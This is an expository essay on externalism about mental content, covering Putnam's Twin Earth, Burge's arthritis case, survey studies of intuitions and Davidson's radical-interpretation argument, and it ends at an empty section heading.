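# Externalism about mental content, and Davidson's case against internalist and reductive theories of mind

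## What mental content is, and what internalists and reductionists claim

Externalism about mental content is the view that what a person thinks depends on their surroundings and past as well as on the state of their body and brain. Internalists deny this. The dispute took its present form in the 1970s, when the American philosophers Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge published thought experiments in which, they argued, people who are physically alike inside mean or think different things. Donald Davidson (1917–2003), also American, reached an externalist view by considering how people learn a language and come to understand one another. He also held a view called anomalous monism, which says that every mental event is a physical event, but that no physical vocabulary can define the mental or bring it under exceptionless laws. A philosopher can accept either view without the other.

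### Beliefs and their contents

Suppose Ruth believes that there is water in the kettle. The word "believes" names her attitude, and the clause after "that" gives its content, which is what she takes to be so. She could instead hope or doubt that there is water, which would be a different attitude with the same content, or believe that the cups are dirty, which would be the same attitude with different content. Philosophers call beliefs, desires, hopes and intentions propositional attitudes because each is an attitude to a proposition, something that can be true or false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Donald Davidson*, to believe a proposition is to hold it true, and to desire something is to want a proposition to be true.

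A true report of one of these attitudes can become false when one description is replaced with another description of the same thing. Davidson used this feature to mark off the mental in *Mental Events* (1970). In most sentences, such a replacement preserves truth. If there is water in the kettle, and the kettle is the object that Ruth's brother stole last year, then there is water in the object that her brother stole. But if Ruth doesn't know about the theft, she can believe that there is water in the kettle without believing that there is water in the object her brother stole. So what she believes depends on how she thinks of the kettle as well as on which object it is.

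To individuate a belief is to settle which belief it is, and so what would count as the same belief or a different one. We individuate beliefs largely by their content. Ruth's belief about the water and her belief about the cups are two beliefs because their contents differ. Ruth and her neighbour can also share a belief about the kettle, even though they have separate brains. So whatever fixes the contents of a person's beliefs also helps to fix which beliefs that person has.

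### Internalism and its denial

The exact definition of internalism uses the term "supervenience". One set of facts supervenes on another when the first cannot differ unless the second does. For example, the picture in a newspaper photograph supervenes on the arrangement of the printed dots, since nobody could change the picture without changing the dots. The two positions are as follows.

Internalism: if two possible thinkers are exactly alike inside their bodies, their attitudes must have the same contents.

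Externalism: there could be two thinkers who are exactly alike inside their bodies and whose attitudes differ in content.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* describes internalism as the claim that contents "locally supervene" on the body or brain, where "locally" excludes anything beyond the skin. Content that physical duplicates must share is called narrow, and content that can differ between them is called wide.

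Externalism in this sense is a fairly modest thesis. Externalists claim only that what is inside a person's body does not always determine what that person thinks (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Externalism About the Mind*). They can accept that the brain contributes a great deal, and even that it determines some contents by itself.

Both sides also agree that a person's surroundings cause beliefs. Ruth looked into the kettle, light reached her eyes, and her brain changed. Internalists add that the present state of her brain fixes the content of her belief, so a brain in the same state would have carried the same belief whatever had caused that state. Externalists deny this. They hold that a thought's link to the world is part of what makes it that thought, in roughly the way that orbiting a star is part of what makes a body a planet.

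Externalists can hold that the mental supervenes on the physical, as long as the relevant physical facts include some outside the person's body. They must reject the claim that the mental supervenes only on physical facts inside the body. Davidson wrote that two events cannot be alike in all physical respects and differ in some mental respect. This is compatible with externalism because "all physical respects" may include an event's causes and surroundings, which can differ between two people who are physically identical from the skin inwards.

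Some philosophers doubt that anyone can draw a satisfactory line between inside and outside. Katalin Farkas points out that if "inside" means inside the body, then a philosopher who thinks the mind is not physical cannot be an internalist. This would exclude René Descartes, whom most writers treat as the model internalist. Farkas and Timothy Williamson suggest that internalists should talk instead about how things seem to the thinker, so far as this is independent of the environment. Brie Gertler argues that no way of drawing the line will sort all the familiar views correctly, so philosophers would do better to drop the debate. Gertler may be right that no definition fits every case, but the question whether physical duplicates must think alike is clear enough to argue about, and the main arguments over Davidson's position concern such duplicates.

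### Where a thought is, and which thought it is

A different doctrine is also called externalism. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that some mental states are partly outside the body. Their best-known example compares two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and takes a notebook everywhere, looks up the address and walks to the same place. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. They conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, and that the entry is part of that belief. Critics such as Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that Otto's thinking depends on the notebook but does not include it.

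Content externalists don't have to take a side in that dispute. They claim that the surroundings help determine which belief a state is, which leaves open where the state is. Similarly, being a planet depends on there being a star, even though no part of the planet is in the star.

The two doctrines also depend on different features of the world. Clark and Chalmers call the externalism of Putnam and Burge "passive", because the outside facts that matter to it are mostly historical. Someone moved overnight to a place where the rivers held a different liquid would still have beliefs about water, because of a lifetime spent with water, and would behave just as a physical duplicate would. Otto's notebook, by contrast, affects what he does today. Clark and Chalmers imagine a Twin Otto, identical to Otto from the skin inwards, who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake and therefore walks there.

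Taken literally, the definition of externalism above covers this case too, since Otto and Twin Otto match inside their bodies but differ in what they believe. But if the notebook counts as part of the thinker, the two thinkers differ internally. Clark and Chalmers suggest that the kind of content that governs Otto's reasoning is internal to the larger system of Otto and his notebook. One could therefore accept everything they say about Otto and still be an internalist, provided the thinker includes the notebook. Davidson held the opposite combination of views, taking thoughts to be states of the person's body whose contents depend on the world.

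### What reductionists want

Internalism is about which facts determine mental content, while reductionism is about whether we can account for the mental in non-mental terms. Philosophers have tried to give such an account in several ways.

A definitional reduction states the meaning of a mental word without using any other mental word. Behaviourists hoped to define belief by what people are disposed to do. Ruth's belief would then consist in many dispositions, such as to say "yes" if someone asks about the water and to press the switch rather than go to the tap.

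A reduction by law requires a bridging law between a kind of mental state and a kind of physical state, for instance that people believe there is water in the kettle if and only if they are in brain state B. Such a law must be strict, with no exceptions and no clause saying "other things being equal". The reduction does not depend on what words mean. Defenders of this approach often compared the mind with lightning, because physicists had to discover that lightning is an electrical discharge and could not have learned it from the meaning of the word.

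Functionalists define a mental state by its role, meaning what causes it and what it causes together with other states. Ruth's belief would be the state that typically arises when she sees water in the kettle and that, combined with a wish for tea, leads her to press the switch. Quite different physical states could play this role in different creatures, which is one reason to class functionalism as non-reductive, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* does. Whether the label fits depends on what "reduction" means. Functionalists give up the one-to-one match between mental and physical kinds. But if they can describe the whole network of roles without mental words, they have still defined the mental in non-mental terms, and in that sense they are reductionists.

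The distinction between types and tokens also matters here. If someone writes the word "tea" twice, the page contains two tokens of one type. Type identity is the claim that each kind of mental state is a kind of physical state, so that believing there is water in the kettle just is being in brain state B. Token identity is the claim that each particular mental event, such as Ruth's noticing the water at eight this morning, is some particular physical event. Type identity implies token identity, as well as exceptionless correlations between mental and physical kinds. Token identity does not imply type identity. Every clock is a physical object, for example, but sundials and quartz watches share no physical structure that could define "clock".

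Davidson thought that other philosophers had blurred this distinction. Charles Taylor, for example, had written that there was no ground for identifying the mental with the physical unless a given mental event was invariably accompanied by a given brain process. Davidson answered that a particular event happens only once, so it cannot be "invariably accompanied" by anything. Taylor must have been thinking of kinds of event, and had therefore built laws into the idea of identity. Davidson also denied that supervenience leads to reduction. He drew a comparison with morality, where one may think that two acts cannot differ morally unless they differ in some describable way, and still have good reason to doubt that anyone can define goodness in purely descriptive terms.

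### Two independent questions

A philosopher can answer the question about internalism and the question about reduction in any combination, and each combination has had defenders.

| | Reductive | Non-reductive |
|---|---|---|
| **Internalist** | Classic type identity theory: kinds of mental state are kinds of brain state | Descartes: the mind is distinct from the body, and its thoughts do not depend on an outside world |
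| **Externalist** | Causal and biological theories: outside causes, or functions acquired through selection or learning, define content | Davidson and Burge: content depends on the surroundings, and no non-mental vocabulary defines it |

Type identity theorists count as internalists because, on their theory, two people with the same brain states would have the same beliefs. Descartes is an internalist only in Farkas and Williamson's broader sense. His place in the right-hand column is easier to defend, since Davidson lists Cartesianism as the view that mental events are neither identical with physical events nor tied to them by laws. Causal and biological theorists look beyond the body for what fixes content, but they describe what they find without mental words. Functionalists may belong in either row of the left-hand column. If a belief's role is confined to the body, duplicates share it.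 Ned Block's "long-arm" functionalism extends the role to the things a person perceives and handles, so duplicates in different surroundings may have different beliefs.

An answer to one of the table's two questions does not settle the other, so Davidson needs a separate argument for each of his views. Externalism, if true, would count against identifying kinds of belief with kinds of inner brain state, but a causal theory of content could still be true. Descartes could welcome the conclusion that the mental is irreducible and remain an internalist. Davidson and Burge belong in the same cell of the table, but Davidson does not share Burge's view that externalism counts against token identity too.

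### The scope of Davidson's claims

Davidson's claims are about propositional attitudes, which we report with "that" clauses. We don't report pains, tickles and after-images this way, and his test for the mental counts them as mental only through a technicality. In *Mental Events* he calls an event mental if some description that uses an attitude verb picks it out. But a collision between two distant stars can be described as the collision that happened just when Jones noticed a pencil rolling across his desk. The test therefore counts the collision as a mental event, and probably every other event too. Davidson admitted that he had failed to capture the ordinary idea of the mental. He did not mind, because he wanted to show that all mental events are physical, and including too many events would only strengthen that conclusion.

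His case against reduction has a narrower range. It depends on beliefs and desires being able to give reasons for one another and for actions. A tickle has no content from which anything could follow, so considerations about rationality do not seem to apply to it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* explains. In a 1974 essay, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), Davidson suggests that intention is central to all behaviour, but adds that if this is wrong, his argument covers psychology only to the extent that psychologists use concepts such as belief and desire. The boundary between thoughts and sensations is not entirely neat, since thoughts can also be conscious, and it may feel like something to think that it is raining. Davidson paid little attention to this conscious side of thinking.

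### Radical interpretation

Much of Davidson's philosophy of mind rests on an imagined task that he called radical interpretation, adapted from the work of his teacher W. V. O. Quine. An interpreter meets a speaker of an unknown language and must work out what the speaker means and believes with no prior knowledge of either. This is difficult because one cannot tell what a sentence means without knowing which belief it expresses, or identify the belief without knowing what the sentence means. Davidson assumes that the interpreter can tell from behaviour that the speaker holds a certain sentence true, before knowing what it means. If the speaker regularly holds a sentence true when a rabbit runs past, the interpreter supposes that the speaker believes there is a rabbit, and that the sentence means that there is one. This step relies on the principle of charity, within which Davidson later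 distinguished two principles, as Lepore and Ludwig report in *Davidson*. Under the principle of correspondence, the interpreter takes the speaker to be responding to the same features of the world that the interpreter would respond to in the speaker's place. Under the principle of coherence, the interpreter looks for attitudes that are largely consistent and that make sense of what the speaker does. The interpreter can revise particular guesses, but Davidson held that nobody could give up charity altogether and still find a speaker to interpret. Lepore and Ludwig also explain how this makes him an externalist. The interpreter assigns contents by looking at what prompts the speaker's beliefs, and Davidson assumes that the interpreter's standpoint reveals what belief is, so content itself depends on those prompting conditions. An internalist could accept the procedure but reject that assumption,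 arguing that outside causes are only the interpreter's evidence for contents that the speaker's brain has already fixed.

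## Twin Earth and arthritis: two arguments that thought depends on surroundings

Some internalists regard outside causes as only evidence of what a speaker thinks. To answer them, an externalist needs two thinkers who are exactly alike inside their bodies but think different things. Putnam described such a pair in 1975, and in 1979 Burge described one man in two possible situations.

### Putnam's argument about words

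The extension of a word is the set of things the word is true of, so the extension of "rabbit" is the set of all rabbits. In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) argued that a speaker's psychological state does not determine the extensions of the speaker's words. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like ours, where some people even speak English. The liquid in its rivers and taps tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the inhabitants call it "water", but it is a different compound from H2O, with a long chemical formula that Putnam abbreviates to XYZ.

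Oscar lives on Earth and has an exact duplicate, Twin Oscar, on Twin Earth. The crucial part of the story takes place in 1750, when nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart.

1. In 1750 Oscar and Twin Oscar are exactly alike inside their bodies.
2. Oscar's word "water" is true of H2O and not of XYZ, while Twin Oscar's word "water" is true of XYZ and not of H2O.
3. Words that are true of different things differ in meaning.
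4. So what is inside a speaker's body does not by itself determine what the speaker's words mean.

Premise 1 cannot be literally true, because the human body is largely water and Twin Oscar's would contain XYZ instead. Putnam gave other examples that avoid this problem. In one, only an expert can tell aluminium pans from molybdenum ones, pans on Twin Earth are made of molybdenum, and people there call molybdenum "aluminium". Oscar and his twin can then be identical molecule for molecule, since neither needs to have either metal in his body. Putnam also wrote that he could not tell an elm from a beech and had the same concept of both, yet his word "elm" was true only of elms. In these examples someone in the community can tell the things apart, so the extensions of ordinary speakers' words seem to depend partly on people who know more.

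Premise 2 needs more defence, because Oscar would have called a glass of XYZ "water" in 1750, and so it may seem that his word was true of it. Putnam replies that when people point at a glass and say "This is water", they mean that something counts as water if it is the same liquid as the liquid in the glass, assuming that the glass holds the stuff they and their neighbours usually call "water". It may take a lot of science to find out whether two samples are the same liquid. So if Oscar had called XYZ "water", he would have made a mistake that chemists could have corrected fifty years later, without any change in the word's meaning.

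Someone could reply that "the same liquid" just means a liquid that looks the same and has the same uses. Burge answers in *Other Bodies* (1982) that anyone who says this about water must say the same about aluminium and helium, which he finds completely implausible. But Putnam did not think that every such word picks out a hidden structure. Martí, in *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms*, quotes his remark that samples of the liquid we call "water" could have turned out to have only superficial features in common. In that case, having enough of those features would have made something water. Some critics think this concession undermines Putnam's example. According to *Externalism without Essentialism*, his verdict about Twin Earth has no support unless he accepts essentialism, the doctrine that a kind of stuff has an underlying nature it could not lack.

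### From words to beliefs

Putnam's conclusion is about what words mean, and he even described the two Oscars as having the same thoughts. Colin McGinn objected in 1977 that the conclusion should extend to beliefs, and Burge agreed. Extending it to beliefs takes three more steps.

5. When people sincerely say what they believe, the content of the belief is what their words mean.
6. So when Oscar and Twin Oscar each say "There is water in this glass", they express beliefs with different contents.
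7. Beliefs with different contents are different beliefs, so what is inside a thinker's body does not by itself determine what the thinker believes.

An internalist may reply that the twins have the same content in mind and merely apply it to different things. Burge accepts a reply of this kind in a simpler case. Alfred looks at a sound apple and believes that it is wholesome. If someone had replaced it with an apple that looked the same but was rotten inside, his belief would have been false. But he would have thought of the apple in the same way, so his state of mind need not have differed. Burge thinks McGinn showed only that the twins' beliefs are about different liquids, as Alfred's would have been about different apples, and he wants to show that the contents themselves differ.

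Putnam gives the internalist's reply some support by comparing "water" with words such as "here" and "I", which keep one meaning while their reference changes with the speaker. If "water" meant "the same liquid as the stuff around here", the twins would mean the same by it, just as people in different towns mean the same by "here". Burge tests this proposal by imagining English speakers who visit Twin Earth. When they say "here", they refer to Twin Earth, so on the proposed meaning they would be right to call the local liquid "water". But Putnam himself holds that they would be wrong. The reference of "water" therefore does not change with location as that of "here" does.

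Burge also gives positive reasons for thinking the twins have different concepts. He sets the story in the present, when chemists on each planet know the local formula, but neither Adam nor his twin has learned it. Adam's twin has never come across water or met anyone who has, and no word in his language translates ours, so it is hard to see how he could have acquired our concept. If he did have it, many of his everyday beliefs would be false, even though he has learned about his surroundings as successfully as Adam. If someone tells them both "Water lacks oxygen" and they believe it, Adam acquires a false belief, while his twin acquires a true one provided XYZ contains no oxygen. Neither belief concerns a particular glass or lake, so the apple case is a poor model for them. Some internalists still look for a narrow content that the twins share.

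### A planet with no water

On Twin Earth, another liquid takes the place of water. Paul Boghossian (1997) asked what externalists should say about Dry Earth, a planet with neither liquid. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the inhabitants are our duplicates and are under the illusion that a clear, colourless liquid fills their lakes and comes out of their taps. Boghossian argued that externalists are committed to implausible claims about what these people think.

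Suppose Dry Oscar says "There is water in this glass". If having Oscar's belief requires some contact with H2O, Dry Oscar doesn't have it. He may have no belief at all and only seem to himself to have one, but that is hard to accept, since he reasons about "water" and looks for it when he is thirsty. Or his word may mean something like "clear, drinkable liquid that fills the lakes". Dry Oscar's concept would then be a compound of other concepts while Oscar's is simple, even though the two men reason with the word in exactly the same way.

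Daniel Korman replied in 2006 that externalists can consistently call the concept either simple or compound. Putnam's account of pointing suggests how the compound answer could be correct. He said that when people point and say "This is water", they presuppose that there is a common liquid to point to, and that fallback conditions apply if there isn't one. Dry Earth has no such liquid, so a fallback condition, perhaps a list of apparent features, could settle what the word means there. It would still be odd for two men who reason alike to differ in whether their concept is compound. But externalists already deny that how someone reasons with a concept fixes what the concept is, and they need not make an exception here. James Pryor's 2007 reply belongs to a related dispute about self-knowledge, over whether externalists could discover that water exists just by reflecting on their own thoughts.

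Dry Earth rules out one careless version of externalism, on which nobody can have a concept like ours of water unless water exists. The ordinary, more modest version does not imply this.

### What people say about invented cases

Burge did not argue for the premise that XYZ is not water. He thought it obvious, widely shared, and stronger than any argument for it. Some philosophers consider this a weak foundation. Robert Cummins objected that learning about the nature of belief takes empirical research, not thought experiments. Many experimental philosophers think intuitions about such cases vary with culture and are too unstable to matter. Since the 1990s, psychologists and philosophers have asked people with no training in the subject about versions of Twin Earth.

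Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O*, recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Each participant read one story about gold, tigers or water. In half the stories, a sample from Twin Earth looked like the real thing but had a different underlying nature. In the other half, it also looked different. Participants then chose the statement they most agreed with: that the sample was gold (or a tiger, or water), that it was not, or that in one sense it was and in another it was not truly so at all. When the sample looked like the real thing, the answers were as follows:

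| Sample | "It is" | "It is not" | "In one sense it is, in another it is not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 6% | 26% | 68% |
| Tiger | 21% | 37% | 42% |
| Water | 21% | 25% | 54% |

Only a quarter of those who read about the water lookalike agreed with Putnam that it was not water. Whether participants chose the two-sense answer depended on the story, and not only on the appeal of the phrase "There's a sense in which". When the liquid did not even look like water, only 15% chose that answer, and 81% said that the liquid was not water.

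Tobia and colleagues take their results to favour the view that words like "water" have two meanings, one based on appearance and one on underlying nature. Other surveys fit this view less well. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (Devitt and Porter, 2021) describes a 2009 experiment in which only 17% of participants chose the answer "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no". Haukioja and colleagues (*Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?*, 2023) put similar stories to 600 people, with three different sets of questions, and did not find what the two-meaning view predicts. In three earlier experiments, Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä (*Reports from Twin Earth*, 2019) found that people count both appearance and underlying nature as central. They also found that the judgements came in degrees, with people more willing to use the familiar word for a new sample the more it resembled the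 standard ones.

These findings count more against Putnam's all-or-nothing verdict than against externalism, which requires only that duplicates can fail to share at least one kind of thought. If "water" has two meanings, and one of them covers only H2O, then Oscar can have thoughts involving that meaning and Twin Oscar cannot. Judgements by degree do not obviously help the internalist either. The standard samples are H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, so the surroundings would still affect how well each speaker's word applied to a new sample. A finding that people go by appearance alone would support internalism, but none of these studies found that.

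We may also learn little from such answers. Devitt and Porter told participants about medieval biologists who described the "catoblepas", a bull-like animal with a drooping head, scales and poisonous breath. The biologists had been watching wildebeest and misunderstood what they saw. One statement about the animal fitted the theory that the word refers to whatever the biologists had observed, and another fitted the theory that it refers only to something matching their description. According to Martí, participants who saw both statements split almost evenly between them, while those who saw only one tended to accept it, whichever it was. Devitt and Porter concluded that unfamiliar words or fantastical stories had made their own experiments and some earlier ones faulty.

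Martí doubts that anyone's first reaction should decide the matter. She asks her students whether pigs would fly if we called birds "pigs", and about 80% of them say yes. They take her to be asking whether the sentence "Pigs fly" would then be true, not whether the animals we now call pigs would fly, and they see the difference once she explains it.

This defence of reflection is reasonable, but it does not show that philosophers' reflective judgements are free of bias. Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025), in *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, found that Italian chemists give chemical composition more weight than lay people do when deciding what counts as water. They also describe a study across ten countries in which participants with more education were more inclined to go by hidden structure, especially for water. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*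 reports that many philosophers rejected Burge's externalism at first, but few still denied it by the early twenty-first century. This shift is some evidence that the arguments survive scrutiny, but weaker evidence that XYZ is not water, since philosophers' schooling may have helped produce that judgement.

Davidson had already declined to rest externalism on the word "water". In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), reprinted in his *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001), he accepts the general moral of Putnam's stories, that the meanings of our words depend partly on the circumstances in which we learned and used them. But he notes that one could insist that "water" applies to anything enough like water to be odourless and drinkable and to support swimming and sailing, in which case the twins could mean the same by the word. Davidson thought externalism would still hold, because it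 depends on the principle behind radical interpretation, that what regularly causes someone to hold a sentence true helps to fix what the sentence means. He stressed that his argument does not depend on science fiction or intuitions about what we would say if things were different. The surveys therefore do little to undermine his version of externalism, although he must defend the causal principle in some other way.

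### Burge's argument from arthritis

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, describes a man with many ordinary beliefs about arthritis. He correctly thinks that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that it is better to have arthritis than cancer of the liver. He also thinks it has spread to his thigh. He tells his doctor, who explains that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, gives up his belief, and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

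Burge then imagines that the patient had lived the same life, physically described, in a different community. The same things happen inside his body, he hears and utters the same sounds, and he has the same pains. But doctors and dictionaries in this community use "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh. Philosophers often call this wider range "tharthritis".

1. The patient actually believes that he has arthritis in his thigh, although he only partly understands what arthritis is.
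2. He could have been exactly the same inside while living in a community that used the word "arthritis" for tharthritis.
3. In that community he would have had no beliefs about arthritis.
4. So the contents of a person's beliefs can depend on how other people use words, even when everything inside the person stays the same.

Here the community's language varies, rather than the liquid as in the water story. The argument also applies more widely than Putnam's, because people can misunderstand almost any kind of word. Burge thought partial understanding was common, or even normal, for many of the words we use.

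There is little reason to doubt that the second situation is possible. Burge points out that the patient could drop dead as soon as he first voiced his fear, so it makes no difference that doctors in the two communities would have answered him differently. Burge also argues that the patient would have no beliefs about arthritis in the second situation, because nobody around him has a word that means arthritis and it is hard to see how he could have picked up the notion. The disputed claim is that he does have such a belief in the actual situation, despite his mistake about what arthritis is.

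Tim Crane denied this in 1991. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that because the patient has the same dispositions in both situations, there is no reason to attribute different concepts to him. Crane thinks the patient has the concept of tharthritis, not arthritis, in both situations. Åsa Wikforss (2001) takes a similar view. On this account, the patient's belief about his thigh was true, and he was mistaken only about which word other people use for his ailment.

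Burge can point out that the patient accepts the doctor's correction. If the patient had meant tharthritis, he could have replied that they were using the word differently and that he was right about his thigh. He and the doctor both behave as though they had been disagreeing about one disease, whereas Crane must say that they meant different things by the word. But this does not settle the matter, because the patient would be equally ready to accept correction in the other community. So Burge needs the further claim that someone who defers to others thinks with their concepts. One might say instead that the patient is willing to change how he uses the word, and that his concept changes when he does.

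### Davidson and the two reports about Carl

Davidson rejected Burge's claim too. He was an externalist, but he did not believe that a community's usage controls what people think in the way Burge described. His own case fitted Burge's pattern quite well. He wrote that until recently he had believed arthritis had to be caused by calcium deposits, and he had not known that gout counted as arthritis.

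Davidson imagines that he and his friend Arthur each tell a man called Smith "Carl has arthritis". Arthur knows what "arthritis" means, but Davidson is mistaken about it. Both are competent speakers of English and have often applied the word to real cases. On Burge's account, they mean the same thing by the sentence and express the same belief about Carl, despite Davidson's mistake.

Suppose that Smith telephones a doctor who is trying to diagnose Carl's illness. If Smith says only that Arthur and Davidson both believe that Carl has arthritis, he may mislead the doctor into taking Davidson's opinion to mean what Arthur's does. Smith would do better to add that Davidson thinks arthritis must be caused by calcium deposits. Davidson argues that the need for this addition shows that the simple report was not quite right, because he and Arthur had expressed different thoughts. When the difference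 matters little, we tend to be lazy and report what people believe in their own words.

Burge can answer that the simple report is true but misleading, and this answer has some force. Suppose Arthur and Davidson both believe that Carl has a dog, and Davidson also believes that all dogs bite. Smith might have to mention Davidson's second belief to a nervous visitor, but few people would conclude that the two men have different beliefs about whether Carl has a dog. The need to add something to a report does not by itself show that the contents differ.

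Davidson anticipated the answer, and his case against it depends on a more general claim. He held that the content of one belief depends on the contents of others, so there is no simple rule for reporting a single thought. What Davidson believes about Carl depends partly on what else he believes about arthritis, and some of that differs from what Arthur believes. It is hard to say how much difference is too much. If any difference in connected beliefs changed the content, Arthur and Davidson could hardly disagree about whether gout is arthritis, since they would not have the same question in mind. Davidson's phrase "not quite right" suggests a more moderate view, that two people's beliefs can be similar enough to report in the same words until the difference matters to someone. That seems a fair description of how we report beliefs. It also explains why we hesitate over Burge's patient, whose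 concept is very like the doctor's but not the same.

Burge also defended his rule by pointing out that people hold themselves and one another to their community's standards when a misunderstanding comes to light. Davidson accepted that they do but denied that this shows what anyone had in mind. It is often reasonable to expect people to know what their words mean, and so to treat them as committed to claims they did not realise they were making. A man who signs a contract without understanding one of its terms may still have to keep to it, but he did not have that term's meaning in mind when he signed. Parents and good citizens may also encourage standard usage because it makes communication easier. Davidson placed only a looser social limit on meaning. People who want to be understood must give their hearers enough clues to work out what they mean, and they can do this without using words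 as everyone else does.

He also resisted Burge because people often misunderstand words slightly, and if Burge were right, they would often be wrong about what they believe. But neither the case of Carl nor Crane's objection depends on that worry. If either objection succeeds, the arthritis case fails to show that duplicates can differ in thought merely because their communities use a word differently. Putnam's cases would be unaffected, because the thinkers in them have dealt with different things.

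The disagreement between Davidson and Burge may also have narrowed. Burge later described an example that did not involve language, in which someone who grows up in surroundings without aluminium cannot have thoughts about aluminium. The habits of other speakers seemed to play no part in it, so Davidson suggested that Burge's position on this point might be close to his own.

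## How causal history fixes what a thought is about

Davidson's case for externalism begins with how people learn words and come to understand speakers of foreign languages. Suppose a speaker holds a sentence true when she sees the moon, and only then. Davidson thinks her sentence is likely to mean something like "There's the moon" and to express the thought that the moon is there. He allows for exceptions, since people make mistakes and believe what others tell them. But he holds that all thought and language must rest on direct connections of this kind.

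Davidson held that the content of basic perceptual thoughts depends on what in the world regularly causes them, a view he called perceptual externalism. He found much the same view in Burge's later papers, and wrote in 1990 that he had been insisting on it for some thirty years.

### How an interpreter begins

A radical interpreter, who knows neither what a speaker means nor what he believes, has to start from the circumstances in which he holds a sentence true. In one of Davidson's examples, a speaker says "raton" each time a mouse appears nearby in good light, and less reliably when the light is poor or his attention wanders. The interpreter concludes that he means, and believes, that a mouse is present. She could be wrong, because if squirrels prompted the same word, mice would not be its regular cause. If the speaker says "raton" when he sees a clockwork mouse, she has to find out whether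 his word covers clockwork mice or the toy has fooled him, perhaps by showing him the mechanism and seeing whether he still uses the word. Davidson's interpreter therefore looks for a pattern in what prompts the word, rather than taking it to mean whatever sets it off, and she can count some uses as mistakes because they depart from that pattern.

Davidson thinks we cannot always settle what someone believes before asking about causes. We rarely notice this in daily life because we mostly talk to people we already understand. If a friend says that the bank is shut, we know what she believes without knowing whether she read a notice or guessed. But we can do this only because we already know what her words mean, and nobody could have found that out without attending to what prompts people to use them.

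His argument for externalism can be set out as follows.

1. An interpreter who starts with no knowledge of a speaker's language can identify the speaker's basic beliefs only by taking them to be about what regularly causes them.
2. A fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about what a speaker means and believes.
3. So the regular causes of a speaker's basic beliefs help to determine what those beliefs are.
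4. The basic beliefs of two people who are exactly alike inside could have had different regular causes.
5. So two people who are exactly alike inside could have beliefs with different contents.

The argument does not settle which of a belief's causes determines what the belief is about. Light and changes in the eye, as well as the moon, help cause the belief that the moon is there. Davidson later brought in a second person to explain why the belief is about the moon and not about the light or the changes in the eye.

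### Is the interpreter's evidence what makes content what it is?

Premise 1 is about how an interpreter finds out what someone thinks, while the conclusion is about what makes it the case that someone thinks it. Premise 2 has to connect the two, and it invites the charge of verificationism, the doctrine that a statement means no more than the observations that would confirm it. Critics complain that this doctrine confuses a fact with our evidence for it. A doctor may have to diagnose measles from a patient's spots, but measles is a viral infection, which a patient could have before any spots appeared. For an internalist, outside causes are likewise only evidence of what someone thinks.

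Davidson claimed that there are no undiscoverable facts about meaning and thought, but he was not a verificationist about everything. He denied that truth is limited to what people can find out, so he could agree that there are facts about distant stars that nobody will ever discover. He also rejected Quine's proposal to tie the meaning of a basic sentence to the stimulation of the speaker's senses. He regarded it as a form of verificationism that led directly to scepticism, since the same stimulation could occur in a very different world. He therefore needs a reason for treating meaning and thought as special.

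Davidson's reason is that people learn language from one another. A child learns her first words, such as "apple" and "dog", when adults use them in the presence of apples and dogs. If she learns to hold a sentence true when there is a fire nearby, the sentence will usually be true when there is a fire nearby, and a word she learns to apply when snakes are present will refer to snakes. He insists that this must be part of any account of what words mean, not only of how we come to use them. The child has no better access to what adults mean than a radical interpreter has. If the meaning of "snake" depended on some further fact that made no difference to when adults use the word, no child could have learned it. The comparison with measles is weak here, because people can catch an infection that nobody can recognise.

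This is a good reason to think that word meanings are open to discovery. Davidson extends the conclusion to thought, arguing that people can generally say what they think. An internalist may reply that the child's brain already supplies her with a concept of snakes, and that her parents only attach a word to it. The public occasions on which they use the word would then help her pick out the right concept but would not give it its content. Davidson denies that we first form concepts and then discover what they apply to. He thinks that in basic cases the application determines the concept. But the internalist disputes this, so Davidson cannot simply assert it. He can fairly ask what would make the ready-made concept a concept of snakes, and internalists need to answer. Until they do, the argument from interpretation is a strong challenge to them, though not a proof.

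A different objection concerns the role of the past. Sosa (2003), in *Davidson's Epistemology*, distinguishes a person's disposition to say "Fire!" when there is a fire from how she acquired it. Most people acquired it by coming across fires, but someone could have been born with it. Davidson himself wrote that two speakers who mean the same thing by an expression need share only their dispositions to use it. If the disposition is enough for having the concept, a person could have the concept of fire without ever having encountered one.

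Sosa's main target is Davidson's answer to the sceptic, but this objection also threatens his externalism. Oscar and Twin Oscar have the same dispositions, since each would call either liquid "water", and they differ only in their pasts. If dispositions alone settled content, the twins would think alike. An interpreter who watched each of them at home would see a different liquid prompting the word, but if Twin Oscar had just arrived on Earth, she would have to know about his past to interpret him correctly. Davidson therefore needs a word's history to help fix its content independently of the speaker's dispositions, and the facts about learning have to support that claim.

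Davidson seems to have accepted something like this. In a late reply that Sosa quotes, he conceded that the case for his externalism depends partly on "a view of the way people are". This makes the case less ambitious but does not weaken it much, because people do acquire their basic words through dealings with things, and a theory of what they think can rely on that fact. It is less clear what the theory implies about thinkers of other kinds, such as someone born with all her dispositions or Swampman, a physical duplicate with no past.

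### Why most basic beliefs must be true

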